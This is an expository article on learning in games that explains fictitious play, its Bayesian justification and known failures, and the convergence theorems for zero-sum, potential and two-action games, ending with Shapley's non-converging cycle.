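# Learning in games: fictitious play, multiplicative weights and the path to equilibrium

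## What does it mean for players to learn an equilibrium?

The theory of learning in games studies people, firms or programs that face the same strategic situation repeatedly and change their behaviour in response to what has happened. It asks whether they reach an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change, and, if so, which one. The subject began in economics and is now as much a part of computer science. Much of it concerns a few simple rules for adjusting behaviour, two of which have drawn particular attention. In fictitious play, a player responds to the opponent's whole past record, while in multiplicative weights, a player shifts probability towards actions that have done well.

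### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game in matrix form consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. Player A wins a penny if the coins show the same face, and player B wins it if they differ. In the matrix, A's actions label the rows, B's label the columns, and each cell lists A's payoff and then B's.

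| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Rock-paper-scissors has three actions. B's payoff is always the negative of A's, so A's is enough.

| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If A shows heads with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff in matching pennies is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's strategy. If q is above one half, for example, A's best response is to show heads. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each player always shows one face, because the loser would switch. In its only equilibrium,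 both players show heads half the time. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both play each action one third of the time.

*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar on Nash's Nobel prize, recounts his proof that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. In it, Harsanyi argues that mixed equilibria may be unstable. If B plays half and half, every strategy earns A exactly zero, so A's only reason to keep to the equilibrium mixture is that B would profit if A left it. This potential instability matters a good deal when players arrive at their strategies by trial and error.

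Both games above are zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved the founding theorem about two-player games of this kind, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Write u(x, y) for A's expected payoff when A plays the mixed strategy x and B plays y. Then

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ].

On the left, A commits to a strategy, and B sees it and chooses the reply that hurts A most. On the right, B commits first and A replies. Von Neumann showed that, with mixed strategies and best play, going second gives no advantage. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is the payoff A can guarantee by playing optimally, whatever B does. The value is zero in matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors.

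The distance of a pair of strategies from equilibrium also has a convenient measure in these games, the duality gap: what A could gain by switching to a best response, plus what B could gain by doing the same. Farina, in *Learning in games*, a set of MIT lecture notes that use the name "saddle point gap", points out that the payoffs the players now receive cancel out of the sum, which leaves

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′).

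Suppose that in matching pennies A shows heads with probability 3/4 and B with probability 3/5. A currently expects 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 pennies a round and would get 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.2 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.1. B currently expects −0.1 and would get 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.6. The gap is the sum of these gains, 0.7, which matches the formula's 0.2 − (−0.5). Neither gain can be negative, so the gap is zero only at an equilibrium, where neither player can improve.

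### Why reasoning alone does not get players there

Nash's 1950 thesis gave what Nash called a "rationalistic and idealizing" argument for why people would play an equilibrium. If rational players can deduce a unique prediction of how the game will go, that prediction must be an equilibrium, because otherwise knowing it would give at least one of them a reason to act against it. At the Nobel seminar, Eric van Damme listed what Nash had to assume: that players deliberately randomise, that they know both the game and its solution, and that the solution is unique.

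*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) works out how much knowledge it takes for players' beliefs to form an equilibrium. A conjecture is the set of probabilities that one player assigns to another's actions. In a two-player game, if each player knows both payoff functions, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Neither has to know that the other knows these things, so the requirement is weaker than many theorists had supposed. With three or more players, they must also share a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information does, and their conjectures must be common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

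The theorem is sharp, but it assumes that each player already knows what the other expects, and most of the puzzle is how players would come to know that. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of this line of work, concludes that such justifications of Nash equilibrium are unsatisfactory, partly because of the common prior assumption.

The difficulty is even clearer when a game has several equilibria. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and drivers can't work out which one to expect just by reasoning about each other's rationality. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) makes the general point that even if everyone knows that everyone is rational, and knows that this is known, players' expectations may still not match.

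Fudenberg and Levine (2016), in *Whither Game Theory?*, observe that traffic engineers routinely assume that commuters' routes form an equilibrium, in which no driver could save time by switching routes, though no commuter could calculate what millions of others will rationally do. They add that in laboratory games the first round of play usually looks little like equilibrium, while later rounds often move towards it.

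Zero-sum games are a partial exception. A player who can solve the game can choose a strategy that secures its value without any beliefs about how the opponent thinks, and if both players do this, they are at equilibrium. Having several equilibria is not a problem either, because any optimal strategy of A forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of B. We must still assume that people can solve the game and that they prefer safety to exploiting a weak opponent.

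### Adjustment through repetition

The rival idea, that players reach equilibrium by correcting themselves, is more than a century older than Nash's thesis. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician Cournot imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who sell in the same market. One owner chooses the output that earns the most given the other's current output, then the other does the same, and they keep taking turns.

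Suppose that two owners produce at no cost and the price is 8 minus their total output. Each owner's best output is then 4 minus half the rival's. If one owner starts at 4, the monopoly output, the other replies with 2, the first moves to 3, the other to 2.5, and the first to 2.75. Each reply halves the distance to 2⅔, where each output is a best response to the other. Cournot described the reactions as "constantly declining in amplitude". He also saw that convergence depends on how the two response curves cross. If they crossed the other way round, the same steps would lead away from the crossing point, but he showed that this could not happen in this market.

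Economists objected to Cournot's account because each owner treats the rival's output as fixed, although it has just changed in response to the owner's own, and a rational seller should notice this. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, traces the objection up to William Fellner in 1949. Streb replies that Cournot never claimed that the owners knew the structure of the game, and that which point is an equilibrium and how players reach it are separate questions.

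Nash's thesis also contained an answer to the complaint, a second interpretation of equilibrium that Nash called "mass action" and that stayed almost unknown for decades. In this interpretation, a large population takes the place of each player, and chance draws one member of each population every time the game is played. The participants need not understand the game or reason about it. They only "accumulate empirical information" about the payoff of each action. If the share of each population using each action is stable, the participants learn the payoff of every action and stop using the inferior ones, and the shares then form an equilibrium.

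This argument depends heavily on the assumption of stability. Nash showed that a settled population of people who have learned what their actions earn must be at equilibrium, but this doesn't establish that a population will settle. Jörgen Weibull, who set out this reading at the Nobel seminar, showed that even Nash's claim needs a qualification. If people only imitate actions already in use, a population in which everyone plays a bad action will play it forever, because nobody is playing a better one for them to copy. Weibull proved that if every action is in use at the start and the process converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

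Play often does not converge. One example is matching pennies when both players follow Cournot's idea and best-respond each round to the opponent's last action. A wants to match, so A copies B's previous coin, while B wants to differ and shows the opposite of A's previous coin.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | +1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 3 | tails | tails | +1 |
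| 4 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 5 | heads | heads | +1 |

Round 5 repeats round 1, so the players cycle forever. They do so from any starting point, because the cycle passes through all four cells of the matrix. The rule can also be exploited. If B noticed A's habit, B could win every round by showing the opposite of B's own last coin.

### The setting

In the models that follow Cournot and Nash, the same game is played round after round by myopic players, who each try to do well in the current round and ignore how their actions may affect what opponents do later. Fudenberg and Levine defend this assumption with a population like Nash's. If players are matched anonymously and at random from a large enough group, a player will hardly ever meet the same opponent again, or anyone that opponent has influenced, and so has nothing to gain by giving up money now to shape others' future play. This defence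 is much weaker for two players who meet every day.

Fudenberg and Levine reasonably reject the idea of explaining equilibrium by treating the whole sequence of rounds as one large game that is itself in equilibrium, since this would explain one equilibrium by assuming a bigger one. Without that assumption, some player's learning rule will usually not be the best reply to the rules the others follow.

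Models differ in what a player sees after each round. With full feedback, the player learns what each of their own actions would have earned. A player who knows their own payoffs and observes the opponent's action can work this out. With payoff-only feedback, often called bandit feedback, the player learns only what the chosen action earned. Lecture notes from Heidelberg University classify learning rules in a similar way: Cournot's adjustment uses the opponent's last action and the player's own payoff matrix, while reinforcement learning uses only the player's own past actions and what they earned. Neither kind of feedback includes the opponent's payoffs. *Regret, equilibrium, and learning in games* (Mertikopoulos, 2026) allows for players who may not know one another's actions or goals, which is far less knowledge than the rationalistic argument required.

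### Three meanings of convergence

In the earlier matching pennies cycle, each player has shown heads exactly half the time after every fourth round, and in between the share differs from one half by less and less. These shares of past rounds, called the players' empirical frequencies, converge to the equilibrium, but the play itself never comes near it. Whether the players "converge to equilibrium" therefore depends on what the phrase means, and the literature uses it in three senses.

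The weakest sense of learning an equilibrium is that the empirical frequencies approach the set of equilibria. Their distance from the nearest equilibrium shrinks to zero, though the nearest one may keep changing. Farina proves a result of this type for zero-sum games in which both players have low regret, roughly meaning that neither could have done much better by always playing one fixed action. The duality gap of the frequencies tests for exactly this kind of convergence, so it can tend to zero while the frequencies keep moving. Suppose A in matching pennies has a copper coin and a silver coin and can show heads with either. At equilibrium A shows heads half the time in total, with any split between copper and silver. If A uses copper for the first ten heads, silver for the next hundred, copper for the next thousand and so on, the share of heads shown with copper swings up and down forever,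 while the gap tends to zero.

A stronger claim is that the empirical frequencies approach one particular equilibrium. If a game has finitely many equilibria, this follows from approaching the set of equilibria, because one more round moves an average over t rounds by at most about 1/t, which is eventually too little to jump from one equilibrium to another. The game with copper and silver coins is an exception only because the coins create a continuous line of equilibria along which the averages can drift.

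The strongest claim is that day-to-day play settles, meaning that the strategies players use in each round approach an equilibrium. If players randomise, their probabilities approach equilibrium while the actions they draw keep varying. The averages then settle there too, but they can also settle when day-to-day play does not, as matching pennies showed.

Which sense matters depends on the purpose. Someone who runs the process on paper to find an equilibrium can use the average frequencies of play, and early work on fictitious play took that view. For predicting behaviour or earnings, the averages can be badly misleading. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a game in which two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In one equilibrium, both mix half and half, and each expects to earn one half per round. Now suppose both start with A and best-respond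 to the other's last choice. Both switch to B, then both go back to A, and so on. Fictitious play can produce the same alternation. Each player's frequencies converge to one half, as in the mixed equilibrium, but both players earn nothing in every round because their choices always match.

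## How does fictitious play work, and what does its user believe?

Fictitious play began as a way to compute the solution of a game. Brown's *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), a six-page RAND Corporation memorandum, described several dynamical systems that come to rest at the solution of a game matrix, including step-by-step versions for digital computers. The method that grew out of this needs only arithmetic. One person plays both sides of the game, and on each turn picks one side's best reply to everything the other side has done so far. Brown published it as "fictitious play" in 1951. That same year, Julia Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* proved that it solves every zero-sum game.

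Fictitious play got its name because nobody had to actually play the game. Fudenberg and Levine recount that early writers saw it as a thought process by which players might compute an equilibrium, and perhaps coordinate on one, before the game began. Economists later used the same procedure to model people who really do play a game repeatedly, so it matters whether a sensible person would behave this way.

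### The rule in counts and in frequencies

Player A keeps a weight for each of B's actions. The weights start at some initial values, at least one of them above zero, and A adds 1 to an action's weight each time B plays it. Before round t, the weight on B's action b is therefore

w_t(b) = w_0(b) + the number of earlier rounds in which B played b.

A divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get a forecast q_t, which gives a probability for each of B's actions. A then plays a best response to q_t. B does the same with A's actions.

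The forecast can also be updated directly. If W is the sum of the initial weights, and e_t puts probability 1 on the action B played in round t, then

q_{t+1} = q_t + (e_t − q_t) / (W + t).

Each observation moves the forecast towards the observed action, but later observations have less effect. With no initial weights, the second round can move the forecast by at most one half and the hundredth by at most one hundredth.

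In the MIT course notes *Lecture 10*, Ozdaglar (2005) calls the initial weights "false counts", as if the player had watched rounds that never took place. Their ratio sets the first forecast, and larger weights make the forecast change more slowly as the player observes real rounds. Suppose B has shown heads three times and tails once. If A started with a weight of 1 on each face, A now expects heads with probability 4/6, or 67%. If A started with 10 on each, the probability is 13/24, or 54%. If there are no initial weights, the first action is arbitrary.

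A doesn't need to know B's payoffs, or even to forecast B's play. The action with the highest expected payoff against B's record is also the one that would have earned the most in total if A had used it in every past round. So A can keep a running total of what each action would have earned and play the one with the highest total.

In the version most writers now use, both players choose at once, each using the record up to the previous round. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out that Brown's version was slightly different: A chooses against B's record, and B then chooses against A's record, including the action A has just taken. Brown mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant. Robinson's proof holds for both versions, but the alternating one dropped out of the literature over the following decades, perhaps because the simultaneous one treats the players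 symmetrically and is easier to analyse.

### Matching pennies, round by round

Suppose both players in matching pennies start without initial weights, choose simultaneously, and show heads whenever their two actions look equally good. Otherwise, A shows the face B has shown more often, and B shows the face A has shown less often. The table lists each player's record before the round, with heads first and then tails.

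| Round | B's record | A shows | A's record | B shows | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0 | heads (tie) | 0–0 | heads (tie) | +1 |
| 2 | 1–0 | heads | 1–0 | tails | −1 |
| 3 | 1–1 | heads (tie) | 2–0 | tails | −1 |
| 4 | 1–2 | tails | 3–0 | tails | +1 |
| 5 | 1–3 | tails | 3–1 | tails | +1 |
| 6 | 1–4 | tails | 3–2 | tails | +1 |
| 7 | 1–5 | tails | 3–3 | heads (tie) | −1 |
| 8 | 2–5 | tails | 3–4 | heads | −1 |
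| 9 | 3–5 | tails | 3–5 | heads | −1 |
| 10 | 4–5 | tails | 3–6 | heads | −1 |

By round 4, B has played tails more often than heads, so A switches to tails and wins three rounds. A has now played heads and tails equally often, and B switches to heads. A then loses four rounds in a row, because B has still played tails more often overall and A keeps choosing tails.

The players pass through the four cells of the matrix in the same order as they did when each responded only to the other's last coin, but they now stay one round in the first, then two, three and four. With this tie-breaking rule, the pattern continues forever, with five rounds of heads–heads next and then six of heads–tails. After 10,011 rounds, both players' shares of heads are within one percentage point of one half, but the current run has lasted 141 rounds, so round-to-round play is further than ever from a random mixture.

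The way players break ties can affect whether fictitious play converges. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, recounts that in some games where each player has two actions, the frequencies converge under one tie-breaking rule but not under another.

### The belief behind the rule

Fictitious play is what a Bayesian would do under one particular belief about the opponent. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities, the prior, and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Suppose A believes that B draws an action each round from the same mixed strategy, independently of everything that has happened, and that A doesn't know what this mixed strategy is. A's prior is then a distribution over mixed strategies. Let it be a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at the mixed strategy (p_1, …, p_k) is proportional to

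p_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × p_k^(α_k − 1),

where the α's are positive numbers that A chooses. If both α's are 1 in matching pennies, every probability of heads is equally likely at the start.

Now suppose that B has played action 1 K_1 times, action 2 K_2 times and so on. If B's mixed strategy is p, the probability of these counts is proportional to p_1^(K_1) × … × p_k^(K_k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, so the exponents add, and A's revised belief is a Dirichlet distribution again, with α_z + K_z in place of α_z. Under a Dirichlet distribution the average of p_z is its own parameter divided by the sum of all of them. A therefore expects action z with probability

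(α_z + K_z) / (sum over all actions b of (α_b + K_b)).

This is exactly the fictitious play forecast, with the α's as initial weights. It doesn't depend on the order in which B played the actions, because A thinks that order carries no information.

A's belief is a distribution over B's mixed strategies. The forecast is the average of that distribution, and A needs only the forecast to choose an action. If B's mixed strategy is p, action a earns the sum over z of p_z × u(a, z), where u(a, z) is A's payoff when A plays a and B plays z. This sum is linear in p, so A's expected payoff depends only on the average of each p_z. Two players with the same forecast, one after four rounds and the other after four thousand, therefore make the same choice, although the second is much surer of the forecast.

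Myopia follows from the same belief. If B draws from a fixed distribution whatever A does, A can't influence B's later actions. A also sees B's action whichever coin A shows, so A learns nothing extra by experimenting. Fudenberg and Levine note that the Dirichlet prior only simplifies the formula. The important assumption is stationarity, meaning that B's distribution stays the same.

### Where the belief goes wrong

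A's belief is false because B is also learning. In the matching pennies run, A's past plays fully determine B's choice. B shows heads in all 281 rounds from 9,731 to 10,011. A puts the chance of heads at about one half throughout, which would make the odds against such a streak more than 10^80 to one. A loses the first 140 of these rounds because B's record still contains more tails than heads.

No amount of evidence will correct this, because A's prior gave zero probability to B responding to what A does, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. A player could start with a prior over richer strategies, but that has its own difficulties. A real player seems much more likely to drop the theory. Fudenberg and Levine call stationarity a reasonable first hypothesis, but they don't expect people to keep it once it obviously fails.

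In matching pennies the mistake loses a player almost nothing. After 10,011 rounds A is 71 pennies ahead, less than a hundredth of a penny per round, and the lead changes hands with each new run. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) gives a case where the mistake loses far more. It resembles the earlier game in which two players earn nothing because their choices always match, but the payoffs are unequal, as in the battle of the sexes, and each player either demands or yields.

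| | demand | yield |
|---|---|---|
| demand | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| yield | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one player always demands and the other always yields. In a third, each player demands with probability 2/3 and expects to earn 2/3 per round. Suppose each player starts with a weight of 1 on the other demanding and √2 on the other yielding. Demanding is the best response whenever twice the weight on "yield" exceeds the weight on "demand".

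In round 1 the comparison is 2.83 against 1, so both players demand and earn nothing. In round 2 it is 2.83 against 2, and both demand again. In round 3 it is 2.83 against 3, so both yield and again earn nothing. The weight on "yield" has risen to 2.41, which is enough for two more rounds of demanding before both yield in round 6. This continues forever, and since √2 is irrational, there is never a tie that might break the symmetry. The frequencies of demanding and yielding converge to 2/3 and 1/3, as in the mixed equilibrium, but neither player ever earns anything.

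Each player's forecast of how often the other demands is correct in the long run. But each wrongly treats the other's choice as independent of their own, when the two players always make the same choice. Fudenberg and Kreps add a third player whose best action depends on how likely the first two are to match. Someone who looks only at the separate frequencies would put that chance at 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, although the first two match every time.

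The example fails if the players alternate as in Brown's version, because B then sees A's second demand before choosing and yields, and the two coordinate from then on. Fudenberg and Kreps also concede that for almost all payoffs in games with two actions each, the players' choices become uncorrelated in the long run. They suspect that larger games are different. In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play from most starting weights ends up avoiding ties almost entirely, whereas players at equilibrium would tie a third of the time. Fudenberg and Kreps could not prove that this holds under small changes in the payoffs. Their more basic complaint, which doesn't depend on that result, is that players who jump between pure actions in ever longer cycles haven't learned to play a mixed strategy, whatever their average play is.

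### How far the belief can be defended

The belief is easiest to justify in games where play settles. An equilibrium is strict if each player's action is the only best response to the other's. Once fictitious play reaches a strict equilibrium, it stays there, because each new forecast is an average of the old forecast and the opponent's equilibrium action, and the player's action is a best response to both. From then on the opponent repeats the same action, and the forecast gets more accurate every round.

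Whether play settles on a strict equilibrium depends on the game and even on the starting weights. In one of Fudenberg and Kreps's examples, play varies for seven rounds, reaches a strict equilibrium in round 8 and stays there. If the column player's payoff in that cell is 4 instead of 4.7, the cell is still a strict equilibrium, but from the same starting weights the column player never chooses the action that leads to it. Play cycles indefinitely, while the frequencies approach a mixed equilibrium.

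A player could instead believe only that the opponent will eventually settle down. Fudenberg and Kreps find this easier to accept but still odd, because each player then assumes that the other will settle sooner than they do. They ask of the original belief, "why should a player imagine that his rivals are so different from himself?"

A more practical defence is that players often have few observations, and a simple rule uses them well. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a complicated rule can overfit a short record. If A wanted to predict B's coin in the matching pennies table from what both players showed in the previous round, A would have to split ten rounds four ways, and would have only one observation of what B does after heads–heads. Counting heads and tails is sensible with so little data. This defence no longer applies after several thousand rounds, when the runs have also become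 too long to miss. A player who suspects that the opponent is changing could also give recent rounds more weight. Cournot's spring owners did this in the extreme, looking only at the last choice. Fictitious play gives the first round as much weight as the latest, which is right only if the opponent has not changed.

Myopic play also needs a defence, which is hard to find when A faces the same opponent repeatedly. In another of Fudenberg and Kreps's games, A earns 1 more from the bottom row than from the top row, whatever B does. A myopic A therefore plays bottom, B learns to reply with the left column, and A gets 2 a round. If A keeps playing top instead, a B who uses fictitious play will eventually switch to the right column, and A gets 3. Fudenberg and Kreps call the assumption of repeated opponents and myopic play "a fairly unsavory combination".

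They too rely on a large population of players matched at random. In one version, everyone hears after each round what share of the population chose each action. The "mixed strategy" in a player's belief is then that share, and no individual has to randomise. A large population justifies the assumption of stationarity less well than the assumption of myopia, because the other players are also learning and the shares keep moving until everyone stops changing their mind.

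## In which games does fictitious play reach equilibrium?

Fictitious play can lead players to equilibrium frequencies even though it usually rests on a false belief. If both players' frequencies converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. An action that keeps a positive share of play must be a best response again and again as the opponent's frequencies approach their limit, so it is also a best response to that limit. It is harder to prove that the frequencies converge, or at least approach the set of equilibria. A game has the fictitious play property if the frequencies always approach this set.

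### Zero-sum games

Robinson's theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game. Let V_t(i) be the total that A would have earned by playing row i in all t rounds so far, and U_t(j) the total that A would have earned if B had always played column j. A picks the row with the highest V, and B the column with the lowest U. Define

D_t = max over i of V_t(i) − min over j of U_t(j).

If there are no initial weights, D_t / t is the duality gap of the empirical frequencies. Robinson proved that the highest V_t(i)/t and the lowest U_t(j)/t both converge to the value of the game, however the players break ties. The gap therefore tends to zero.

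*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* proves the theorem by induction on the size of the matrix. With one row and one column, D is always zero. The induction step assumes that the theorem holds for every smaller game made by deleting rows or columns. For any small ε > 0, there is then a block length T such that T rounds of play in any of these smaller games add less than εT/2 to D. The proof divides the whole history into blocks of T rounds.

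In some blocks, at least one row or column is never a best response. The players are then effectively playing a smaller game, so D rises by less than εT/2. In every other block, each row and column is a best response at some moment, so each of A's totals is the highest at some point during the block's T rounds. If no payoff exceeds a in absolute value, a total changes by at most a per round, so A's totals end the block within 2aT of one another. The same is true of B's. A's lowest total can't exceed B's highest, because the payoff of the two frequencies against each other lies between them. So D is at most 4aT, however large it was before.

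After the last block of this kind, D grows by less than ε/2 per round on average, so D_t ≤ 4aT + εt/2, which is less than εt once t exceeds 8aT/ε. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) found that the induction still works if players respond to slightly distorted totals, provided the distortion stays bounded as the totals grow.

The induction is ingenious but gives little feel for why the gap closes. A version with continuous time makes this much clearer. Suppose that both players act at every instant, and that at time t each plays a best response to the other's average play up to t. A's highest total belongs to the row A is playing now, so it grows at exactly the rate at which A is now being paid. When another row takes the lead, the two are tied, so the highest total doesn't jump. B's lowest total belongs to the column B is playing now, and it grows at the same rate,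 because B's payment is A's income. The difference between the two totals therefore never changes:

t × gap(t) = constant, so gap(t) = constant / t.

The gap halves between time t and time 2t. On the logarithmic scale s = ln t, it satisfies d(gap)/ds = −gap. Hofbauer (1995) and Harris (1998) proved convergence in continuous time, and *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes how Harris's result also implies convergence of ordinary, discrete-time fictitious play.

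In ordinary fictitious play, a player chooses a row before seeing the opponent's current action, and by the end of the round a different row may have the highest total. A's highest total therefore rises by at least what A earned, and B's lowest by at most that much. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) points out that D therefore never shrinks. In the earlier matching pennies run, D grows from 4 after ten rounds to 142 after 10,011, while the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.014. The growth of D matters less and less relative to t because round t moves the frequencies by at most 1/t, so play follows the continuous path more closely over time, though how closely depends on the game. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) construct games where the gap closes extremely slowly.

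### Games with a common interest

Fictitious play also reaches equilibrium when all players have the same payoffs. This result extends to potential games, in which there is a function P of everyone's actions such that when one player changes action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as P. Each player's best responses are therefore the same as if P were everyone's payoff. In *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*, Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved that every game with the same best responses as a game with identical payoffs, including every potential game, has the fictitious play property, with any number of players.

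The argument follows P as the frequencies move. Take two players with frequencies x and y. In round t + 1, each frequency moves a fraction δ = 1/(t + 1) of the way towards a best response. P is linear in each player's strategy, so the change in P is

δ × (A's possible gain + B's possible gain) + δ² × (a bounded term),

where a player's possible gain is what switching to a best response would add against the other's frequencies. These gains are never negative. The δ² terms add up to a finite amount over all rounds, and P itself is bounded, so the sum of δ × gains must be finite too. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the gains can't stay above any fixed level.

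The gains can't keep returning to such a level either. Frequencies move slowly, so gains that are large at round t stay fairly large for a number of rounds proportional to t, during which P rises by a fixed amount. Since P is bounded, this can happen only finitely often. Both gains therefore tend to zero, and the frequencies approach the set of equilibria.

The demand-or-yield game from the previous section is a potential game, where P is 0 if both players demand, 1 if exactly one demands and −1 if both yield. The theorem guarantees that the frequencies converge to equilibrium, and in that section they converged to 2/3 for demanding and 1/3 for yielding. P averages only 1/3 at this equilibrium, compared with 1 at either equilibrium where one player demands and the other yields. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the frequencies reach or whether the players' choices are coordinated.

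Berger has a simpler argument for Brown's alternating version. Unless there are exact ties, when A switches rows, the new row must do better than the old one against B's latest action, because that action is the only new entry in A's record. The same is true of B, so each switch raises the switching player's payoff against the other's current action. In a potential game, each switch therefore raises P, and since there are finitely many combinations of actions, the players must eventually settle on one of them.

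### Dominated actions and small games

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponent does. It is never a best response, so fictitious play never uses it, except perhaps in an arbitrary first round. Its share in the opponent's forecast then shrinks toward zero, so the opponent eventually stops playing any action that was a best response only because of it. If repeating this elimination leaves one action per player, fictitious play converges to that pair, as Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1991. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) gives a symmetric zero-sum example. With a small payoff of 0.01, A's payoffs are as follows.

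| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | −0.01 |
| b | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Action c dominates a, and once a is eliminated, c dominates b. If both players start with a, then after one round b has a total payoff of 1 against past play and c has 0.01. Both players switch to b, and each round of b adds nothing to b's total and 0.01 to c's. After about a hundred rounds c overtakes b, and both players choose c from then on.

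Games with two actions per player mostly reduce to cases already covered. If neither player has a dominant action, we can label the actions so that either both players want to match or one wants to match and the other to differ. If both want to match, we can give them a common payoff without changing any best response. If only one does, we can rescale the payoffs to make the game zero-sum, again without changing any best response. Fictitious play depends only on best responses, so the theorem for common-payoff or zero-sum games applies.

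Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in all two-player games with two actions each, but only under a particular tie-breaking rule. Monderer and Sela later found such a game in which a different rule prevents convergence. An extreme example shows how this can happen. A and B each show a coin. A earns 1 if the coins match, and B earns nothing either way. Every action is always a best response for B, so B may show heads until they make up 70% of B's record, then tails until heads fall to 30%, and keep alternating this way indefinitely. In equilibrium, A must show only heads if B's share of heads is above one half, and only tails if it is below. But A alternates between long stretches of heads and long stretches of tails, so A's record never comes close to all heads or all tails.

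Convergence is restored if we exclude degenerate games, in which some action of one player leaves the other exactly indifferent between two actions. In 2005 Berger extended the result to nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions and the other has any number. The explanation is again short in continuous time. Let A be the player with two actions, let p be the share of A's past play that went to the first action, and let d be that action's average advantage over the second against B's past play. B's best response depends only on p and A's only on d, so we only need to track these two numbers. On the logarithmic time scale, p moves towards 0 or 1, and d moves towards a value set by B's current action, each at a speed equal to its distance from the target.

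This motion shrinks the area of any patch in the (p, d) plane. It therefore can't have a repeating cycle, because it would carry the patch inside the cycle onto itself, leaving the area unchanged. Paths in a plane that can't cycle must come to rest, and they can rest only at an equilibrium. This argument doesn't extend to games with three actions per player, because describing the players' records then takes four numbers, and a loop in four dimensions doesn't enclose a region that has to shrink.

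*Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (Sparrow, van Strien and Harris, 2007) lists further classes of games in which fictitious play reaches equilibrium. These include several types of supermodular game, in which a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other.

### Shapley's cycle

Before the 1960s, some game theorists conjectured that fictitious play would converge in every game. Shapley refuted this in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) with a game that has only three actions per player. Here is the game, with colours for the actions.

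| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| green | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| blue | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

A scores a point when both players choose the same colour, and B scores a point when B's colour comes right after A's in the cycle red, green, blue, red. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each colour with probability 1/3 and earn an average of 1/3 of a point per round.

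Under fictitious play, A picks the colour B has chosen most often, and B picks the colour after A's most frequent one. Suppose both start with red and keep their last colour when there is a tie.

| Run | Rounds | A | B | Length | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | red | red | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2–3 | red | green | 2 | B |
| 3 | 4–7 | green | green | 4 | A |
| 4 | 8–14 | green | blue | 7 | B |
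| 5 | 15–26 | blue | blue | 12 | A |
| 6 | 27–45 | blue | red | 19 | B |
| 7 | 46–74 | red | red | 29 | A |
| 8 | 75–118 | red | green | 44 | B |

To see why the runs grow, consider run 8. It lasts until B's count of green overtakes B's count of red. At the end of run 3, B's most frequent colour was green. During run 4 blue caught up, and it then pulled ahead by another 12 rounds in run 5. During run 6 red caught up with blue, and it pulled ahead by another 29 in run 7. Green now has to make up both leads, 12 + 29 = 41, plus three extra rounds because a player switches only after a tie is broken. The same reasoning applies to every later run:

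length of run n = length of run n − 1 + length of run n − 3, plus 3.

If each run is θ times as long as the one before, then θ³ = θ² + 1, so θ ≈ 1.466. Six runs make a full cycle, so each cycle is almost ten times as long as the one before. By the time a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all rounds played so far, enough to change the frequencies substantially. The share of rounds in which A has played a given colour rises to about 59% by the time A stops playing it, then falls to about 13% before A plays it again. In matching pennies the runs also get longer, but only by one round each time, so each run's share of all rounds played shrinks toward zero.

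Shapley proved that the cycle occurs in a class of games with the same ordering of payoffs. It also occurs under any tie-breaking rule, with alternating moves, and in continuous time. He concluded that for fictitious play to fail, a game "must contain elements of both coordination and competition". Here the players compete over who scores, but both want to avoid the three cells where neither does.

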